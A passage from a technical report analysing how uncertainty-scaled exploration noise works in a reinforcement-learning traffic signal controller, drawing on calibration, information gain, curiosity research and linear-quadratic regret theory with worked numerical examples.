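The size of the adjustment step also affects the width and coverage of the intervals. Chandra and colleagues tried steps from 0.01 to 0.20 and obtained average relative widths between 0.43 and 0.48. Raising the step from 0.05 to 0.20 widened the intervals by 12 per cent and lowered coverage from 91.4 to 87.8 per cent.

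The paper does not specify whether the σ̄ in equation 82 is taken before or after calibration. The difference may be small in the paper's tests, because the forecaster's calibration error was only 0.012 before the conformal step. It could matter more in another city or with a different forecaster.

Calibration does not turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty either. A single multiplier scales both by the same factor. *CLEAR* (2025) addresses this problem by also adjusting the ratio between them. For example, an ensemble might estimate only half of the true random variation but the right amount of epistemic uncertainty. Calibration on familiar traffic, where random variation dominates, would then give a multiplier of about 2. During a detour, that multiplier would also double the epistemic part, which was already correct.

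### From map cells to intersections

For each of the 16 intersections, STREAM-RL takes a weighted average of the forecasts for the cells around it, where the weight wᵢ is the share of the intersection's area that lies in cell i. The variance of this average is

σ_int² = Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢwₖρᵢₖσᵢσₖ

where ρᵢₖ is the correlation between the errors in cells i and k, and ρᵢᵢ = 1. For two cells with equal weights and standard deviations of 10, this becomes

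σ_int² = 25 + 25 + 50ρ

If the errors are independent, σ_int is 7.1, because an error in one cell often offsets an error in the other. If they are fully correlated, nothing cancels and σ_int stays at 10.

The assumption about whether errors are independent matters more with more cells. With 16 equally weighted cells, σ_int falls to 2.5 if the errors are independent but stays at 10 if they are fully correlated. Assuming independence would therefore make the noise depend on how finely the map is divided. Errors in neighbouring cells are unlikely to be independent, since the same crash or rainstorm can affect both.

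STREAM-RL assumes that the correlation falls with the distance d between cells, as ρ = exp(−d/ℓ). At a distance of ℓ, the correlation is 0.37, which gives 8.3 in the two-cell example. Chandra and colleagues compared this assumption with two alternatives:

| Assumed correlation | Reward | Episodes without a constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| None between different cells | 14.3 | 93.1% |
| Falls with distance | 15.1 | 95.2% |
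| Learned by the network | 15.4 | 95.8% |

The ordering is plausible, but the differences are small. Over ten training runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the standard version were ±1.7 for reward and ±2.1 percentage points for safety. The results for both alternatives fall within these intervals, so chance could explain the differences. The correlation also changes the uncertainties in the controller's state, so it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement came from exploration.

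Chandra and colleagues don't make clear which covariance estimate they used. The appendix describes another method, which estimates the covariances from past forecast errors and sets them to zero for cells more than 10 km apart. They also don't explain how cells on a map of Beijing correspond to intersections in a simulated four-by-four grid. Without a close match, the forecaster's uncertainty might have little to do with the traffic that the controller was learning to manage.

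### One number for the whole network

Equation 82 needs a single σ̄, but Chandra and colleagues do not specify how they combine the 16 intersections. Equation 38 uses a mean, which is the most natural reading here too. A mean can hide a local incident. If 15 intersections have an uncertainty of 0.1 and a crash raises the last one to 1.0, the mean is

(15 × 0.1 + 1.0) / 16 = 0.16

With β at 10 seconds per unit, the noise rises from 1 second to 1.6 seconds at every intersection. The controller explores only slightly more at the crash site, and it makes the same increase everywhere else for no reason.

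| How the noise is scaled | Noise at the crash site | Noise at each of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| By the network mean | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| By the network maximum | 10 s | 10 s |
| Separately for each intersection | 10 s | 1 s |

The maximum rises after the crash, but using it raises the noise across the whole city. One faulty detector could also set the noise for all 16 intersections. The maximum tends to rise with the size of the network, too. If ordinary estimates vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest of 16 will average about 0.135, and the largest of several hundred will average more.

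Scaling each intersection separately puts the noise where the uncertainty is:

aⱼ = πⱼ(s) + βσⱼεⱼ

where j is the intersection. STREAM-RL already calculates every σⱼ and includes it in the controller's state, so this would require little extra computation. PPO would need to use each σⱼ in its likelihoods instead of a common σ̄. A possible drawback is that an incident also affects traffic upstream, where a change of timing may be more useful than at the crash site itself. The controller could allow for this by including neighbouring intersections in each σⱼ with a smaller weight.

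Averaging over time can hide information in the same way. If the forecast covers the next four 15-minute periods and only the first has become more uncertain, the mean over all four rises by a quarter as much, even though the next green times will affect the first period most directly.

### The noisy TV problem

Even with a separate σⱼ for each intersection, the controller can explore in the wrong places if σⱼ mainly measures random variation. An extreme case comes from research on curiosity, in which a program earns extra reward for encountering things it cannot predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a curious agent that finds a television showing static. Every image is unpredictable, so the agent keeps earning the extra reward and stays to watch, although it learns nothing that improves its predictions.

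A traffic equivalent might be an intersection next to a railway crossing with irregular freight trains, where queues remain hard to predict even after years of observation. STREAM-RL would have no incentive to seek out such conditions, because uncertainty lowers its reward, but it would keep adding large perturbations there indefinitely.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which measures of uncertainty avoid the problem. They used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version, the random disturbance to the car's movement was equally large in all states. In the other, it was larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. An ensemble of neural networks learned to predict the movement, and they compared three measures:

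- Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.
- Entropy measures how spread out the ensemble's combined prediction is. For a normal distribution it equals log σ plus a constant, so it contains the same information as the total standard deviation.
- Expected information gain is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. It is zero when all the models predict the same distribution, however wide that distribution is.

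If the predictions are approximately normal and the models agree on the random variation, the expected information gain for a single quantity is

½ log((σ_ale² + σ_epi²) / σ_ale²)

where σ_ale and σ_epi are the aleatoric and epistemic standard deviations. Two illustrative roads show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Familiar road by the railway crossing | Quiet road on a new detour |
|---|---|---|
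| Random variation | 4 vehicles | 1 vehicle |
| Disagreement between models | 0.5 vehicles | 2 vehicles |
| Total standard deviation | 4.0 vehicles | 2.2 vehicles |
| Expected information gain | 0.008 | 0.80 |

Noise scaled by the total standard deviation would be almost twice as large by the railway as on the detour, whereas noise scaled by disagreement would be four times as large on the detour. Information gain favours the detour even more, because it also accounts for how a single observation reveals less when outcomes are very random.

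Caron and colleagues first let the car move at random and updated the ensemble every 64 steps. Expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions of the task, while prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values. Entropy stayed higher in the version with state-dependent disturbances, where it reflected randomness that more data could not remove.

Entropy or information gain then served as an extra reward for a controller trained on imagined rollouts of 100 steps. Each combination had 20 runs of at most 1,000 steps.

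| Random disturbance | Solved with information gain | Solved with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all states | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Depends on the state | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With state-dependent disturbances, the gap of ten runs is hard to attribute to chance. It is wider than the gap of seven runs with constant disturbances, as expected from the theory, but 20 runs are too few to establish that difference. Planning was also essential, since ordinary PPO earned no more than random actions with constant disturbances, whichever extra reward it received.

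Caron and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the model, information gain approaches zero as data accumulate. For a Gaussian process with p inputs and a true function of smoothness α, their bound on information gain shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + p/α)), where n is the number of observations. With α = 2, halving the bound takes eight times as much data for two inputs and about 4,000 times as much for 20. A traffic state can easily contain more than 20 numbers, so the bound alone doesn't ensure that exploration will fade within a useful time.

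When data are scarce, disagreement between models can also reflect randomness in traffic rather than missing knowledge. If arrivals per cycle typically vary by 4 vehicles around their mean, an average over 16 cycles is typically off by 1 vehicle, and an average over 1,600 cycles by 0.1. Models trained on different small samples will therefore disagree more about a road with very random arrivals than about one with regular arrivals.

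Hou and colleagues measured how much this can matter in a different version of Mountain Car. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers, much like switching on the television. They then counted what share of 100 regions of the state space each method visited:

| Source of the extra reward | Without the random control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
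| Prediction error minus estimated random variation | 33% | 13% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

Disagreement worked best without the random control but lost about a third of its coverage when the control was present. Subtracting an estimate of the random variation performed poorly in both cases. In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, this method took about 400 steps to stop favouring random images.

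Hou and colleagues propose learning progress, a method that rewards a reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the model's latest update, and the reward is the logarithm of the old error minus the logarithm of the new one. If the mean squared error for a detour falls from 16 to 8, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. By the railway crossing, the error stays at 16, so the reward is zero. This method lost the least coverage, but its lead over disagreement with the random control was well within the variation between its five runs.

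For a traffic controller, disagreement between world models is probably the most practical replacement for the forecaster's σ. Learning progress can serve as a check on whether exploration is still improving the predictions. Both require models that keep learning during exploration, and STREAM-RL's world models don't.

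## What the noisy actions teach the model

Chandra and colleagues add noise to gather informative data, although STREAM-RL's predictive models never learn from that data. In a controller whose models keep learning, noise separates the effect of a longer green from the effect of a longer queue, because green length and queue length otherwise tend to change together.

### Telling the green apart from the queue

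Let x be the number of vehicles by which a queue exceeds its usual length, and u the number of seconds by which the green exceeds its usual length. A very simple world model is

x′ = ax + bu + w

where x′ is the excess one cycle later, a is the share of the excess that would remain without extra green, b is the effect of one extra second, and w is random variation with standard deviation σ_w. If the policy always adds k seconds for each extra vehicle, then u = kx and

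x′ = (a + bk)x + w

Only the sum a + bk can now be estimated from the data, however many cycles the controller records. Suppose k is 1. The two models below make the same predictions for every action the controller has taken, but different predictions for actions it has not tried. In both, the queue starts 10 vehicles longer than usual.

| Extra green | Excess predicted with a = 1, b = −0.5 | Excess predicted with a = 0.7, b = −0.2 |
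|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 vehicles | 7 vehicles |
| 10 s (the policy's choice) | 5 vehicles | 5 vehicles |
| 20 s | 0 vehicles | 3 vehicles |

If the first model is correct, 20 extra seconds of green clear the excess. A controller that had learned the second model would add 35 seconds, taking 15 more seconds of green than necessary from the other road.

Independent noise η with standard deviation s removes the ambiguity. The green becomes u = kx + η, and the model becomes

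x′ = (a + bk)x + bη + w

Because η has nothing to do with the queue, any relationship between η and x′ must come from b. After N cycles, the variance of the estimate of b is about

σ_w² / (N·s²)

If σ_w is 5 vehicles, the standard error after 100 cycles of 90 seconds each (two and a half hours) is 0.25 with 2 seconds of noise and 0.06 with 8 seconds. The two models in the table differ by 0.3 in b, so 2 seconds of noise would barely be enough to tell them apart in that time. Reaching the same standard error as with 8 seconds of noise would take 1,600 cycles, or 40 hours.

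Besides noise, anything that changes the green without a matching change in the queue helps the model learn b. If training changes k from 1 to 2, the old data give a + b and the new data give a + 2b, and the difference is b. A maximum green also helps, because the queue can keep growing after the green has stopped. But late in training the policy changes little, and on an approach that seldom reaches its green limits, noise may be the main source of such variation left.

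### What the noise costs in noisy traffic

Under the formula, larger noise is better in every state, so the formula alone does not justify more noise when the forecast is less certain. That would require the extra noise to be more useful in uncertain conditions than elsewhere. The following calculation is original to this report and assumes that σ̄ measures only random variation, which is most of what a forecaster like STREAM-RL's learns to estimate.

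Each cycle adds s²/σ_w² to the precision of b, which is one divided by the variance. If the noise is proportional to the random variation, so that s = βσ_w, each cycle adds

β²σ_w² / σ_w² = β²

The controller learns the same amount per cycle in predictable and unpredictable traffic, because the larger noise only makes up for the more random outcomes. The cost does not stay the same. Near the best green time, the average loss from a perturbation grows roughly with its square, as cs² for some constant c. That makes the cost cβ²σ_w² per cycle, and the information per unit of cost is

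1 / (cσ_w²)

Exploration is therefore the best value when outcomes are least random, which is when the rule explores least.

The difference can be large. Suppose a controller has 100 quiet cycles with σ_w at 2 vehicles and 100 busy cycles with σ_w at 8, and β is 1 second per vehicle. The table compares the rule with two other ways of distributing the same total cost.

| Noise | Quiet cycles | Busy cycles | Standard error of b |
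|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to σ_w | 2 s | 8 s | 0.071 |
| Fixed | 5.8 s | 5.8 s | 0.033 |
| Only in quiet traffic | 8.2 s | none | 0.024 |

Fixed noise yields 4.5 times as much information as scaled noise here.

The calculation assumes that the response to green time is linear, that the random variation is independent from cycle to cycle, and that the estimate gives more weight to the quiet cycles. It ignores clipping and any harm that carries over to later cycles. It also assumes that c is the same in all traffic, but c is probably higher in heavy traffic, where a lost second of green takes longer to make up. This would strengthen the case against the rule.

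The assumption most likely to fail is that b is the same in quiet and busy traffic. If it differs, experiments in quiet traffic give no information about b in busy traffic. Estimating both values with equal precision then requires noise proportional to σ_w, as under the rule. But equal precision requires a lot of disruption to traffic. Minimising the sum of the variances of the two estimates for a given amount of disruption makes the noise proportional to the square root of σ_w, so busy cycles would get twice as much noise as quiet ones instead of four times as much.

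The conclusion reverses if σ̄ measures how little the model knows about b. Let τ be the standard deviation of its uncertainty about b. For a perturbation of η seconds, the earlier formula for expected information gain then becomes

½ log(1 + τ²η² / σ_w²)

With σ_w at 5 vehicles, an 8-second perturbation yields an information gain of 0.25 on a new detour where τ is 0.5, and 0.003 on a familiar road where τ is 0.05. The model therefore learns almost 80 times as much on the detour from the same disturbance to drivers. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues proved a general version of this result for systems with Gaussian random variation in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023). The information from a whole run is at most the sum of such terms, each of which depends on the ratio of epistemic to random variance. Adding more noise when uncertainty is higher can thus be worth the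 disturbance to drivers, provided that the uncertainty is epistemic and concerns the effect of the signals.

### Errors that signal timing cannot reduce

Traffic forecasts can also be wrong about demand, meaning how many people travel, when and where. A green time barely influences that. Suppose the forecast of a queue on the first morning of a detour has three independent sources of error:

- The average number of arrivals is unknown, with a standard deviation of 8 vehicles.
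- Arrivals vary randomly around their average by 4 vehicles.
- The rate at which the queue empties is uncertain, which adds 3 vehicles.

The total standard deviation is 9.4 vehicles. Learning the emptying rate perfectly from perturbed greens would reduce it only to 8.9. Counting the arriving vehicles for long enough would reduce it to 5, and a detector can count them whatever the signal shows. Most of the epistemic uncertainty in this example would therefore disappear without exploration, yet the rule adds more noise because of it.

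STREAM-RL's σ̄ cannot distinguish these sources. Its forecaster predicts traffic from past traffic and does not take signal timings as an input, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what a longer green would do. The world models do take the action as an input, which is another reason to prefer their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

Retraining such a forecaster on the data from exploration could even make matters worse. Without the signal timings, it would mistake the effects of the noise for random variation in traffic and raise σ, which would in turn increase the noise. In the simple model above, σ would settle where

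σ² = σ_w² + b²β²σ²

With σ_w at 5 vehicles and b at −0.5, the estimate settles at 5.8 vehicles when β is 1 second per vehicle and at 8.3 when β is 1.6. When β is 2 or more, there is no solution, and the noise would grow until the limits on green times stopped it. Giving the forecaster the actual signal timings would prevent this. STREAM-RL avoids the problem only because its forecaster stops learning before exploration starts.

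Other parts of traffic do respond to signals. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a corridor with a fixed number of trips between each origin and destination. The controller could not change the number of trips, but it could change where vehicles waited. Giving the cross street more green time at the upstream intersection let fewer vehicles into a congested link, and giving the corridor more green time downstream let more out. With a fixed signal plan, queues on some links exceeded 100 vehicles. The trained controller substantially reduced congestion under the same demand.

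The information a perturbation gives about these responses depends on its size and duration. A queue's discharge rate is the easiest to learn, but only while there is a queue. Ten waiting vehicles need about 20 seconds to clear at two seconds each. Extending a 30-second green to 34 seconds therefore reveals almost nothing about the discharge rate, whereas shortening it to 16 seconds leaves about two vehicles behind. The value of b thus depends on the state, and many random perturbations on a lightly used approach will have no visible effect.

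Spillback occurs when a queue fills a road and blocks the intersection behind it. Because it begins only when the road is full, a model trained on shorter queues cannot learn its effects from small perturbations. Larger noise would provide the missing data, but only by causing spillback.

Drivers change routes even more slowly. They may choose another road if an intersection becomes worse for them, but they are unlikely to notice a perturbation that lasts for one cycle, or even for 15 minutes, and then reverses. To learn how route choice responds, a controller would probably have to keep a changed timing in place for days or weeks, and independent noise of any size averages out over that time.

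### Choosing what to try

In equation 82, uncertainty determines only how much the green times change, and the direction of the change is random. Even with a separate noise level for each intersection, the controller would try shorter greens as often as longer ones, no matter how many short greens the data already contain.

Independent noise also seldom changes the greens together. It moves all 16 in the same direction about once in 33,000 decisions, which is nearly a year at one decision every 15 minutes. If the effects of the greens simply add up, a model can still estimate each one from mixed data. Coordinated changes matter when the effects interact, such as when a queue spills back only if several intersections along a road release too much traffic at once.

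Directed exploration chooses actions because they are expected to improve the model. OpAx, a method by Sukhija and colleagues, uses the information bound described above as its objective. At the start of each episode, it plans a policy that should visit states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is high relative to random variation. Because the true dynamics are unknown, it plans optimistically, using the plausible dynamics that would yield the most information. It updates the model after each episode. Sukhija and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of systems modelled by Gaussian processes, the epistemic uncertainty shrinks to zero everywhere the policies can reach.

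The OpAx experiments covered simulated robots and other standard control problems. On a pendulum, random actions reduced the model's largest uncertainty more slowly than directed exploration did. In Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, a model trained on random actions failed to solve the task because reaching the top takes a coordinated sequence of moves. The optimism contributed less, since planners that aimed for the same uncertain states but used the model's average prediction often did about as well. But the random controller drew its actions from the whole permitted range, so these results do not show how directed exploration compares with moderate noise around a competent policy.

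In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Liu, Peng and colleagues added directed exploration to DreamerV3, a general method that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Their method trains five small networks alongside the world model to predict a compressed form of the next observation. It uses the variance u of the networks' predictions twice.

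The first use is as a reward for exploration:

r_total = r + w·u

The weight w determines how much the controller will give up to visit unfamiliar states. Its role is similar to β's, but it changes which actions the policy prefers instead of adding random deviations to them. By contrast, STREAM-RL's reward penalises forecast uncertainty.

The second use is to discard imagined rollouts that are probably wrong. The method flags a predicted state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above its recent average for that step of the rollout. If it flags at least a quarter of the states in a rollout, the policy does not learn from that rollout. Each step has its own average because disagreement normally grows as predictions reach further ahead. A single threshold for all steps performed worse because it treated this growth as a sign of error.

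Liu and colleagues tested the method on highway driving in the simulator CARLA and on six simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each:

| Measure | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with both uses of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward | 375 | 476 |
| Distance driven | 391 m | 502 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 2,449 | 3,064 |
| Average score on the robot tasks | 456.5 | 607.9 |

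In the driving test, the exploration reward and the filter each helped on their own, and the combination did best. Five networks worked better than three, but seven or ten brought little further gain. Crash intensity rose by 25 per cent, so a higher reward did not mean gentler driving, although the increase may be because the car drove 28 per cent further. The robot results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 did much worse from images than from direct measurements.

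These experiments support using disagreement to choose actions, but they did not test the rule in equation 82. For traffic signals, the filter may be easier to adopt, because it changes only what the policy learns from and adds no new experiments on the street. Its limitation is that models can agree and still be wrong, as the earlier results for graph networks showed.

An accurate model of everything is also more than a signal controller needs. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) asks which data would most improve a particular decision. It uses a procedure called certainty equivalence: estimate the model by least squares, then choose the policy that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. A matrix called the model-task Hessian measures how errors in the model translate into a worse decision. For a small error δ in one parameter, the loss is about

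½Hδ²

where H is the entry of the matrix for that parameter. If H is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, an error of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The second parameter could have an error ten times as large before it did as much damage.

The effect of green time on a nearly empty side street might be very uncertain and still have an H close to zero, because the street gets the minimum green under any plausible value of that effect. Scaling the noise by uncertainty alone would add exploration there, but the result would not change the timing. On a busy approach, H can be large even when the uncertainty is small, because a small error in b shifts many seconds of green between two full roads.

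The theory covers stable linear systems, so it does not apply directly to queues that spill back. In tests by Sukhija and colleagues, a controller that explored for only one task learned a model that worked considerably worse on new tasks, so a city that later changes its priorities, for example to favour buses, might need to explore again.

### How world-model signal controllers gather data

Recent signal controllers with world models use simpler methods. In *ModelLight*, Huang and colleagues started with 80 per cent random phase choices and never went below 20 per cent. In each training round, the controller collected an hour of data, or 360 decisions, from each of two simulated intersections, for a total of 200 hours over 100 rounds. A version with 10 rounds came close to the best earlier method. The rate of random choices did not depend on uncertainty. The spread of the networks' predictions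 would have been a poor guide anyway, because each network learned from a different training intersection, and differences between the intersections alone could make the predictions differ.

In *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used occasional random phases when they first trained their controllers. The policy and the environment model learned from the same data. In a new traffic setting, controllers trained elsewhere guided the early exploration. The program compared each controller's predictions with the traffic that followed and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. A new intersection could therefore start with timings that had worked under similar conditions, which is likely to be less disruptive than starting with random ones.

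Li and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 corridor controller on its own decisions in the simulator SUMO. Every 100 seconds, the controller could lengthen or shorten the north–south green at each intersection by 2 seconds or leave it unchanged, within a range of 30 to 70 seconds. Moving from the initial 50 seconds to either limit therefore took at least 10 decisions, or almost 17 minutes. Such small steps prevent sudden large changes but still allow sustained ones. Training more often on the same recorded data did not make the controller learn noticeably faster.

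Another way to reduce exploration is to learn how traffic responds in other cities. In *Planning Under Observation Mismatch for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang and colleagues trained a shared traffic model on two simulated road networks and adapted it to a third with at most 60 one-hour episodes. A separate component, the adapter, translated the local sensor readings into the quantities that the model used. The adapter learned almost as well from the logs of a fixed-time controller as from new interaction. It only has to learn what the sensors measure, so it does not need varied signal timings. The same logs would be poor data for learning the effect of green time, which never varies in them.

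## How large the exploration coefficient should be

Chandra and colleagues report no value for β. The clearest guidance on its size comes from linear-quadratic control, a branch of control theory in which researchers have worked out how much exploration noise is worthwhile.

### The trade-off in linear-quadratic control

In a linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random variation, and each step has a quadratic cost. The queue model x′ = ax + bu + w is the simplest example. A suitable cost per cycle is

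qx² + ru²

where x is the excess queue and u the extra green. The second term is there because extra green takes time from the other road. If the controller knew a and b, a standard formula would give the best policy, u = kx. A controller that has to learn a and b does worse, and its regret is the total extra cost over T steps:

Regret(T) = Σ (qxₜ² + ruₜ²) − T·J*

where J* is the average cost per step under the best policy. Regret includes the cost of the noise as well as the cost of acting on a wrong model.

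Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed a controller that fits a and b to its data, acts as if the estimates were exact, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The noise costs an amount proportional to s² at every step, or Ts² in total. The error in the estimates is proportional to 1/(s√T), and they proved that a small error raises the cost per step in proportion to its square. Over T steps this comes to T × 1/(s²T), or 1/s². Without the constants, therefore,

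Regret ≈ 1/s² + Ts²

The regret is smallest when the noise variance s² equals 1/√T. For 10,000 steps, the best s is 0.1, which gives a regret of 100 + 100 = 200. Doubling s to 0.2 gives 25 + 400 = 425, and halving it to 0.05 gives 400 + 25 = 425.

The result holds only when the error is small. Mania and colleagues compare their controller with an earlier, more cautious one, designed to perform acceptably under any model within the margin of error. The cautious controller has a weaker guarantee, with regret growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T, but that guarantee holds for larger errors. A traffic controller could therefore start with a cautious policy and rely on its best estimate only after collecting some data.

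*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that no learning method can improve on √T regret in general, and that simple random noise achieves it. The limit follows from the ambiguity described in the previous section. A controller that follows u = kx exactly can learn only the sum a + bk, and deviating from that policy worsens control.

This result is unusually favourable to random noise. Simchowitz and Foster note that in reinforcement learning with discrete states, the same approach can take exponentially longer than careful exploration. Making small changes to an already reasonable green time probably resembles the linear-quadratic case, but discovering a coordinated plan that prevents spillback does not.

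The right amount of exploration also depends on the size of the road network. The optimal regret grows as √(dᵤ²dₓT), where dᵤ is the number of actions and dₓ the number of state variables. Doubling the number of intersections doubles both, which makes the regret 2.8 times as large in total and 1.4 times as large per intersection. The formula is for a model in which any green may affect any queue, so a model that rules out effects between distant intersections should need less exploration.

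These results apply only to systems that some policy can keep stable. The algorithm in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (Wang and Janson, 2020) has to start with such a policy, and returns to it whenever the state or the estimated k becomes too large. For traffic, this policy can be an existing fixed or actuated plan if it keeps queues from growing indefinitely. No plan can do so when demand exceeds the intersection's capacity, so the results do not apply in that case.

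### The trade-off in seconds of green

Suppose a is 1, b is −0.5 and σ_w is 5 vehicles, as in one of the earlier examples. With q = 1 and r = 0.5, the best policy adds one second of green per excess vehicle, and the average cost is 50 per cycle. Noise with a standard deviation of s seconds adds exactly s² to this:

| Noise | Average cost per cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 2 s | 54 |
| 5 s | 75 |
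| 8 s | 114 |

If b is off by a small amount δ, and a is off by the matching amount that keeps a + bk correct, the error adds about 33δ² per cycle. An error of 0.1 in b, a fifth of its true value, adds only about 0.3.

With these constants, the two parts of the regret are 833/s² and Ts². The best fixed noise is about 1 second for one day of 90-second cycles and about half a second for 10,000 cycles, or ten days. The best s depends on the fourth root of the ratio between the penalty for errors and the penalty for noise, so making the error penalty 16 times as large would only double it. The 8 seconds used for the detour in earlier examples would be far too much here.

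These figures apply to a controller that learns a model by regression. PPO also needs noise to estimate its gradients, and at half a second those estimates are very imprecise. STREAM-RL's policy updates may therefore need more noise than its world models would.

Wang and Janson showed that, in the long run, total regret multiplied by the variance of the estimate of b approaches a constant, whichever of their noise schedules the controller uses. In the queue example, the constant is 25. A standard error of 0.05 (a variance of 0.0025) therefore requires 10,000 units of regret, as many units as accumulate over 200 ordinary cycles, or five hours of traffic. Halving the standard error would quadruple the regret. In their simulations, the formulas were accurate even after few steps, although regret varied greatly from run to run.

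### What a constant coefficient does

The noise in these schedules depends on the time since learning began, whereas under STREAM-RL's rule it depends on σ̄. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows that the rule can produce the best schedule without tracking time if σ̄ measures the right quantity.

Let σ̄ be the standard error of the estimate of b, and let I = 1/σ̄² be the precision. The rule gives the noise a variance of β²σ̄² = β²/I. If the noise is the only source of information, and the units are such that σ_w = 1, each step adds the variance of the noise to the precision:

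dI/dt = β²/I

Starting from no information, the solution is

I = β√(2t)

so the variance of the noise is

β²/I = β/√(2t)

This falls as one over the square root of time, the optimal rate. Let c₁ be the cost per step of a squared error of 1 in b, and c₂ the cost per step of a noise variance of 1. The cost at time t is (c₁ + c₂β²)/I, and adding it up over T steps gives

Regret = √(2T) · (c₁/β + c₂β)

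The best coefficient is therefore

β = √(c₁/c₂)

The regret is proportional to σ_w, but the best β does not depend on σ_w. In the queue example, c₁ is 33 and c₂ is 1, so the best β is 5.8 seconds per unit of error in b. The noise is then 1.7 seconds when σ̄ is 0.3 and 0.3 seconds when σ̄ is 0.05.

The choice of β also doesn't need to be exact. Doubling or halving β from its best value raised regret by 25 per cent, whereas doubling or halving the best fixed noise level more than doubled regret. If β is too small, the error shrinks more slowly, so the noise stays larger for longer, which partly compensates for the low β.

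Traffic patterns change, so the controller also has to keep its estimates current. If b drifts randomly in small steps, the precision eventually levels off, and the best coefficient becomes √(c₁/(2c₂)), 29 per cent lower than before, regardless of how fast b drifts. With β at 4.1 in the queue example and b typically drifting by 0.1 a week, the noise would settle at about half a second. A schedule that reduces the noise to zero would eventually leave the controller with outdated estimates.

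Exploration also needs time to pay off. A perturbation costs c₂s² once, while the better estimate saves a little in every later cycle. The saving exceeds the cost only if the number of remaining cycles is greater than

c₂σ_w² / (c₁σ̄⁴)

In the queue example, this is about 12 hours of operation when σ̄ is 0.2, 8 days when it is 0.1, and 4 months when it is 0.05. For a detour that will last a week, there is little reason to explore once the error in b is below 0.1. This limit is quite sharp because, with the fourth power, halving σ̄ multiplies the time by 16.

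### How the result depends on the uncertainty estimate

If σ̄ measures random variation in traffic, the noise never fades and the regret grows in proportion to T. If that variation is 5 vehicles and β is 1 second per vehicle, the noise stays at 5 seconds. The average cost in the queue example then stays at 75 per cycle instead of 50, however much the controller has learned.

Disagreement between world models can fail in the opposite way, by making the controller stop exploring too soon. Wang and Janson show that errors in predicting the next state shrink as 1/√t under all their schedules, while the error in b shrinks more slowly, as roughly t^(−1/4) under the best one. Predictions depend mostly on a + bk, which the controller learns quickly from ordinary operation. The two models in the earlier example made the same prediction for the policy's own green time and different predictions only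 for other greens. A controller that measured disagreement only for the policy's choice would find none and stop exploring.

A better measure is how much the models disagree about the effect of changing the green time. Each model can predict the queue for a green 4 seconds longer than planned and for one 4 seconds shorter. The difference between the two predictions, divided by 8, is that model's estimate of b. The spread of these estimates across the ensemble is the σ̄ needed for the derivation.

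Lowering β over time can help or hurt, depending on which quantity σ̄ measures. The table extends the derivation to five cases:

| What σ̄ measures | Coefficient | Noise variance falls as | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in b | Constant | 1/√t | √T |
| Error in b | Falls as t^(−1/4) | t^(−3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Random variation | Constant | Does not fall | T |
| Random variation | Falls as t^(−1/4) | 1/√t | √T |
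| Disagreement at the policy's own action | Constant | 1/t | T/log T |

If σ̄ already shrinks, reducing β as well makes the noise fade too quickly. Over 10,000 steps, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, although the constants also differ. If σ̄ measures random variation, reducing β restores the optimal rate, but the noise then depends on how unpredictable traffic is and how much time has passed, not on what the controller still has to learn.

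### When added noise is unnecessary

The √T limit applies when the controller knows nothing about a and b in advance. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) examines controllers that know the general form of the system and must estimate only a few parameters. If natural variation is enough to identify those parameters and the assumed form is correct, regret grows only as log²T without added noise.

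Vehicles that miss a green are still waiting in the next cycle, so an engineer might fix a at 1. The change in the queue then depends only on b, the green and random variation, and the controller can learn b from the greens it would choose anyway. In the queue example, those greens ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds, which would be as informative as 5.8 seconds of added noise in the original problem, without any change to the greens.

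But if a were really 0.9, because some drivers turn off before the signal, the estimate of b would be wrong by 0.1 even with unlimited data. Perturbing a few greens would reveal the mistake, so a little noise is still useful for checking the assumptions.

If ordinary operation provides a steady flow of information, σ̄² falls as 1/t and the variance of uncertainty-scaled noise automatically falls with it, so regret grows only logarithmically. A 1/√t schedule would keep adding noise that the controller no longer needed.

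### Noise levels in simulated control tasks

The theory assumes a linear system and a controller that is already close to optimal. For tasks where neither is true, the evidence comes from experiments. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) reports 14,400 training runs, with 20 for each combination of six simulated control tasks, four learning algorithms, five noise scales, three schedules and two types of noise.

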